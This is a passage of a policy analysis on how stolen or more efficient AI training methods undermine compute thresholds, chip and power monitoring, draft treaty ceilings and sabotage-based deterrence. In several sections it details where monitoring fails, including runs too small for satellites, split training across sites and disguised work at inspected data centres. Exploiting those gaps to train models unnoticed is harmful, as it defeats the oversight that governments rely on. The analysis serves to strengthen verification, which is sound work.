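The European Commission can already designate a model below the EU's compute threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, regardless of whether the developer stole its methods, invented them or distilled another company's model. The developer's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision, and the developer must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

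The main weakness is that the European Commission has to find the model first. In principle, a model as capable as the most advanced ones belongs in the systemic-risk class whatever its training compute. But under the Commission's current guidelines, developers have to notify it of a new model only if the model crosses the compute threshold. A company with a very efficient training method can therefore release such a model without notifying the Commission.

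The Commission may also have too few staff to look for such runs. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Nor has it prioritized clearer criteria for systemic risk. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for the year but moved work on the criteria down the list.

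Designation also works less well against a thief that wants to match last year's best model, which is where stolen methods are most useful. The Commission expects the level of ability that counts as "most advanced" to rise as models improve, so the thief's model may no longer qualify. If that model can help someone make a weapon, it is just as dangerous as it would have been a year earlier. A fixed test for that ability would catch it even if a comparison with the current frontier didn't.

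SB 53 has no power of designation. Developers may report incidents involving models below 10^26 if they wish, but the law doesn't require it.

### Regulating developers instead of models

A law could instead apply to everything a large AI company does, regardless of the size of any one run. SB 53 does this to a small extent through its whistleblower protections, which apply at any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP. They cover warnings about catastrophic risks from any of the company's foundation models, including smaller ones. An employee responsible for safety could therefore report a dangerous but efficient model that the rest of the law doesn't cover.

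A rule like this would work well against an established company that learned a competitor's methods by hiring its staff. The company would already be subject to the law, so training its next model with less compute wouldn't exempt it. A new company is harder to cover because it may have little revenue, and SB 53 doesn't treat it as a frontier developer if its only large run stays below 10^26 FLOP.

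Research spending would be a poor trigger for the same reason. A company that steals training methods can skip many of its victim's experiments, so it could fall below a spending threshold even more easily than below a compute threshold.

California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. All three favour a FLOP count over a test of capability, so California may well keep its compute threshold even as FLOP counts become a less reliable guide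 to what a model can do.

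## When a run becomes too small for verification and intelligence to notice

Reporting laws depend on developers counting their own computing operations. A government trying to detect a foreign rival's training run has no such count, so it has to look for chips, electricity, buildings and people. A rival with better methods can use fewer chips and less power, which makes its run harder to find. A plausible theft of training methods could shrink a run of about 10^26 FLOP from a size that can usually be found by satellite to one that may be missed.

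### From operations to chips and megawatts

The number of chips a run needs depends on their speed and on the time available:

chips = FLOP / (peak speed × share of peak speed reached × seconds)

The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100 chip, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). At 40 per cent of that speed, one H100 completes 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days. The chip alone draws 700 watts, but *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts a facility with 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts, or one kilowatt per chip.

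| Run (FLOP) | H100s needed for 100 days | Power | H100s after a 3.2-fold saving | Power after the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 29 MW | 9,100 | 9.1 MW |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 2.9 MW | 910 | 0.9 MW |
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.3 MW | 91 | 0.09 MW |

The last two columns use the top of the plausible range of savings from a complete theft. At the bottom of that range, a 1.3-fold saving, the largest run would still need about 22,500 chips.

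Other assumptions give quite different chip counts. If the chips reached only 25 per cent of their peak speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 47,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues assume that the run uses 8-bit numbers, which double the H100's peak speed, and that the chips reach 50 per cent of that peak. Under these assumptions, which they call realistic but optimistic, the same run would take about 12,000 H100s.

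Newer chips reduce the number of chips needed further. Suppose a chip is 2.5 times as fast as an H100 and draws 1.5 times as much power, roughly like Nvidia's next generation after the H100. A run of 10^25 FLOP would then need about 1,200 chips and 1.8 megawatts. If stolen methods also cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.2, the run would need about 370 chips and just over half a megawatt. Monitors can allow for faster chips by counting in H100-equivalents, but the run would still use less electricity.

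### What monitors can see

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, examined eight proposals for policing AI chips. A monitor has to stop the misuse of chips it knows about, make sure new chips go to supervised data centres, and find hidden chips. They conclude that finding hidden chips fails first as runs get smaller. The table combines their findings with the conversion above.

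| Facility (H100-equivalents) | Largest 100-day run (FLOP) | Cooling equipment visible from above | Data centres that use at least as much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.4 × 10^25 | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual on a building this small | 335 to 1,325 worldwide |
| 1,000 | 3.4 × 10^24 | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 3.4 × 10^23 | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

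Satellites are most useful at the top of this table. Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings up to nine times that size have a cooling tower, so a row of towers on a small building stands out. A hundred H100s fit in a shipping container and use the same kind of cooling units as 43 per cent of American commercial buildings.

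One classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four below. The sample is small, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their detection threshold of 10,000 chips rests on this one public study. Intelligence agencies may do better. But the threshold applies only to sites that nobody is trying to hide. If a state were hiding facilities, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think monitors could rule out ones with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

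Electricity records can reveal a site that looks ordinary from above, because AI chips use a lot of power day and night, but so do smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that nobody has published a false-alarm rate for this method. A 100-kilowatt data centre uses no more electricity than many of the millions of mid-sized commercial customers in the United States.

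Chip sales leave records even when the data center is small. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could identify many of the remaining owners, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs only 29,000 H100s, so the untraced chips could already supply many such runs. Using stolen training methods to cut that number to 9,100 would make little difference to a state with access to those chips, but it could help a smaller buyer avoid attention.

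Monitors inside a data centre can watch the chips directly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which the operator records what its chips have done and inspectors check the record, for example by repeating some of the work. The operator must then show that any unexplained chip time is too little for a forbidden run.

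Koopmanschap and Barten argue that on-site monitoring still works well as runs shrink, because inspectors can watch every chip individually. But smaller runs require more exact accounting. A data centre with 100,000 H100s can perform 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. To rule out a secret run of 10^24 FLOP, inspectors must account for 99.7 per cent of that work. If stolen methods let the operator do the same training with 3.2 times less compute, that figure rises to 99.9 per cent.

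According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, software has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy on cooperative cloud systems, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Tamper-resistant meters built into the chips would be more reliable, but developing them could take 18 months to four years, and it could take another four years for enough data centres to have them.

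Without inspectors, a government may see a data centre but not know what its chips are doing. A state that already has several sites with 100,000 chips can therefore train a model at one of them while appearing to run chatbots for customers, and it doesn't need stolen methods to hide the run. Stolen methods matter more for detection when a rival would otherwise have to build a conspicuous site, or when an agreement already has inspectors in all the large sites.

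### Ceilings in proposed treaties

Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted their agreement for the second of these situations. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Owners would have to keep any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored data centre.

They chose 16 chips so that the limits would work together. On their optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The owner of an unmonitored cluster could therefore cross the lower limit but would find it impractical to reach the upper one. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the chip limit would affect few hobbyists.

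Better methods would let a rival do more in those two years. DeepSeek-V3's main run took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. With methods 3.2 times as efficient as DeepSeek's, a rival could match it with about 10^24 FLOP, which would take 16 chips two years. With methods ten times as efficient, the same chips would need about eight months. These estimates ignore the chips' memory, which the draft also limits. Training a model of that size would probably require more memory than the chips have.

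The draft treaty is more vulnerable to stolen post-training methods. Anyone can download a capable open model, and no treaty could recall the copies, so Scher and colleagues would limit further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 3.75 per cent as much compute as the model's main run, or about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. A stolen method that cut this by a factor of 1.3 would bring it under the limit, and 16 H100s could then complete the run in about ten weeks. The rival would still be breaking the rules if it didn't report the run, but it could use an unmonitored cluster.

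Other proposals set much higher ceilings. Koopmanschap and Barten list one by Al Ramiah and colleagues that would ban runs above 10^25 FLOP. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) both put the ban at 10^27, with oversight from 10^25. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 290,000 H100s for 100 days, so monitors could hardly miss the site. But a rival that needed 3.2 times less compute could stay under the ceiling and train a model that would otherwise have taken 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP.

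Aguirre's plan also counts the training compute of any larger model that helped train a smaller one. That would cover distillation, which the EU's count largely leaves out. It wouldn't help with stolen training methods, because the thief's run doesn't use the victim's models.

### Why monitors have to look for smaller clusters

Scher and colleagues set their ceiling slightly below the compute used for near-frontier models in 2025, partly as a buffer against better algorithms. They assume algorithms improve 3x a year, and infer that monitors would have to track clusters a third as large each year to keep the same level of assurance. They also worry about sudden jumps, citing an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

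Barnett, who helped write that draft, makes the same point about ever smaller clusters in his August 2026 paper. He adds that the damage would last, because nobody can withdraw a method once it is widely known. He calls continued algorithmic progress "almost impossible" to reverse, whereas governments could undo some of the other threats he discusses, such as a refusal to admit inspectors.

The table shows how quickly the cluster needed to train an ability could shrink, starting from one that takes 10^26 FLOP today, or 29,000 H100s for 100 days. The yearly rates of improvement cover the range that Barnett cites, which includes Ho's best guess of tenfold. The calculation doesn't account for faster chips.

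| Cluster that would be enough | At 3x a year | At 10x a year | At 60x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 1.0 years | 0.5 years | 0.3 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 3.1 years | 1.5 years | 0.8 years |
| 100 H100s | 5.2 years | 2.5 years | 1.4 years |
| 16 H100s | 6.8 years | 3.3 years | 1.8 years |

At any of these rates, such a run would begin to become too small for satellites to detect within about a year. A rival that steals methods six months ahead of its own would reach each threshold in the table up to six months sooner. That matters little if progress is slow and the table covers seven years, but it matters a lot if monitors have only a year or two to build an inspection system.

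Barnett doesn't know when the clusters would become too small to govern. Nobody yet knows how much compute a catastrophically dangerous model would take, so governments might pass the point of no return without noticing. He recommends that they start tracking chips now and keep chip production concentrated in a few places, since both would be useful however much compute such a model takes.

Developers can also split a run among several sites so that no single site is large. Barnett would restrict research into such distributed training. Scher and Thiergart cite the practice as one reason to track individual chips rather than only look for data centres.

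### Restricting research and checking the restrictions

If better algorithms make every compute ceiling less effective, an agreement that lasts more than a few months also has to slow algorithmic progress. Barnett accepts this and relies on the draft by Scher and colleagues for the details. The draft would restrict research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, and research into more efficient AI chips. It would allow work on specific applications such as drug discovery.

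Limits on chips alone can't stop research into better training methods. In his earlier catalogue of training innovations, Barnett found that a cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them, and the draft allows 16 without supervision. The coalition would therefore have to watch people as well as chips. Its proposed methods include interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers would receive protection and, if necessary, asylum.

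Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people are capable of such research. They estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Governments could plausibly keep track of the technical staff and conference attendees, and a secret programme would struggle to recruit many of the best-known researchers without anyone noticing their absence.

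Barnett points out several weaknesses. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. States may be no more willing to open classified research programmes than military data centres, and even an honest state would struggle to prove it had none. AI systems that can do the research themselves would make restrictions on people far less effective. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models did not seem obviously capable of this. By August 2026, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, by the company's own measure.

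These restrictions would be less effective against a rival that steals a training method than against one that has to invent it. The thief needs competent engineers or AI agents to make the method work, but not the few hundred people who could have invented it. Interviews with leading researchers might reveal nothing, because none of them would have to be involved.

A successful ban could also keep stolen methods useful for longer. Normally a thief's advantage shrinks as other developers discover the same methods. If research stopped everywhere, that wouldn't happen, and a method that gave a 3.2-fold saving in compute on the day the agreement began might still give the same saving five years later. The rival could also use it on any chips it had hidden at the start, even if monitors tracked every chip made afterwards.

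### When monitors don't know that a method has spread

When a method is published, monitors can test it at several scales, work out how much compute it saves, lower the ceiling and look for smaller clusters. If a company keeps the method secret and nobody steals it, monitors only have to worry about that company. Theft is harder to deal with because a second developer has the method while everyone else still bases their estimates on the assumption that it doesn't.

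Suppose analysts believe that training a dangerous model takes 10^25 FLOP. They might concentrate on sites with at least 2,900 H100s and dismiss a site with 1,000 as too small. If stolen methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.2, the smaller site would be large enough, and the analysts would be wrong to dismiss it even if they had counted its chips perfectly.

Under the draft agreement, the coalition's technical body would keep the ceilings up to date by testing models from declared runs to learn what developers can achieve with a given amount of compute. But declared runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only methods on an approved list, and inspectors would read the code to check. The coalition would therefore learn from the tests what the approved methods can do, but nothing about a better method that a rival was keeping for an undeclared run.

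The same inspections could spread methods further. Developers would have to show all the code and data for a monitored run to the technical body, which would share information about declared runs with both the United States and China. The draft bars inspectors from carrying away storage devices or data, but they could still remember a method that fits in a few sentences. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their plan.

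Governments could ask their own leading developers, in confidence, how much compute their unpublished methods save, then set the ceiling as if rivals already had those methods. Monitors would need only the size of the saving, which they could share without revealing the methods. This wouldn't cover a foreign company's discoveries, and a developer might understate its savings to avoid tighter rules. It would still be better than basing the ceiling on published research alone.

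### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some strategists would rely on threats where a treaty is out of reach. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which is modelled on nuclear deterrence. If a state made an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's review of the debate, describes the expected sabotage as cyberattacks on data centres or strikes on the computing and energy infrastructure that training needs.

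A state can't sabotage a project it doesn't know about. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, says that the arrangement would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could disrupt it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than the proposal admits. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that the proposal's red lines are unclear and that nobody could monitor them. It also questions whether sabotage would stop a rival's progress.

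In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to such criticisms by arguing again that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage, so states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it. That is plausible, but it only explains why a state would want to act. It doesn't address the critics' point that a state might not observe enough to know when or where to act.

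Stolen methods worsen both of the problems the critics raise. For the most part, a state can attack only the installations it can see, and a rival that needs less compute can use a less conspicuous site. Destroying a data centre also leaves the rival with the methods, which it can use again on other chips.

Suspicion of theft could be dangerous even if no theft had occurred. A government that believed its rival had a training method ten times as efficient would have to treat a site with 3,000 H100s as if it had 30,000. Sites with 3,000 are much more common than sites with 30,000, and nearly all of them are harmless, so the government might attack one by mistake. Deterrence depends on each side being fairly confident about what the other is doing, and uncertainty about training methods reduces that confidence.

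### Margins, informants and surprising models

One response is to leave a margin by looking for sites smaller than monitors think a dangerous run would need, such as 900 H100s instead of 2,900. The figures for data centres worldwide give a rough idea of the extra work. If the number of data centres rises steadily between the sizes in the earlier table, allowing for a 3.2-fold saving in compute would about double the number of sites to check, and allowing for a tenfold saving would multiply it by five. A treaty organisation could probably manage the doubling. Neither margin helps once the relevant sites are too small to recognise from outside.

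Lowering the compute ceiling to leave a safety margin has a bigger downside, because it also forbids or burdens harmless work. Scher and colleagues accept that downside because they think superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. Governments that worry more about cyberattacks or economic rivalry may not accept it.

Informants could be more useful than satellites for small runs. Scher and colleagues, who assessed ways to verify another country's compliance, rate satellites as very useful for clusters of 10,000 H100s, unreliable for 1,000 and no use for 100. They rate whistleblower programmes as very useful at every size down to 16 H100s. Nobody has tested these ratings. Koopmanschap and Barten are less optimistic because a smaller facility employs fewer people and attracts less attention.

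As training runs shrink, the number of people who know about them probably falls more slowly than the number of chips. Scher and colleagues counted 559 authors on Meta's Llama 3 paper and 199 on the DeepSeek-V3 paper. The largest Llama 3.1 model took more than ten times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, but Meta's paper had less than three times as many authors. This is weak evidence because companies differ in whom they list, but it suggests that a run too small for satellites to detect could still involve enough people for one of them to reveal it. AI agents could weaken this safeguard by replacing some of those people.

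A theft also creates potential informants, such as the person who took the methods and the people who received them. Counter-intelligence officers who uncovered the theft could warn monitors to look for smaller runs, but many such thefts may go unnoticed.

Analysts can also look for models that are much better than a rival's known chips should allow. Such a model would justify a closer look, because the rival may have hidden chips or better methods than anyone thought. But a 3.2-fold saving is small compared with the 41-fold spread that Mertens and colleagues found between efficient and inefficient models, so a model trained with stolen methods could easily pass as the work of a good team. Distillation could also make a model better than the rival's chips would suggest.

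This clue also appears only after the rival has trained the model, and it never appears if the rival keeps the model secret. By then a ban on training has failed, and Barnett points out that nobody can verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a model. Monitors could still use the discovery to lower the compute limit for later runs.
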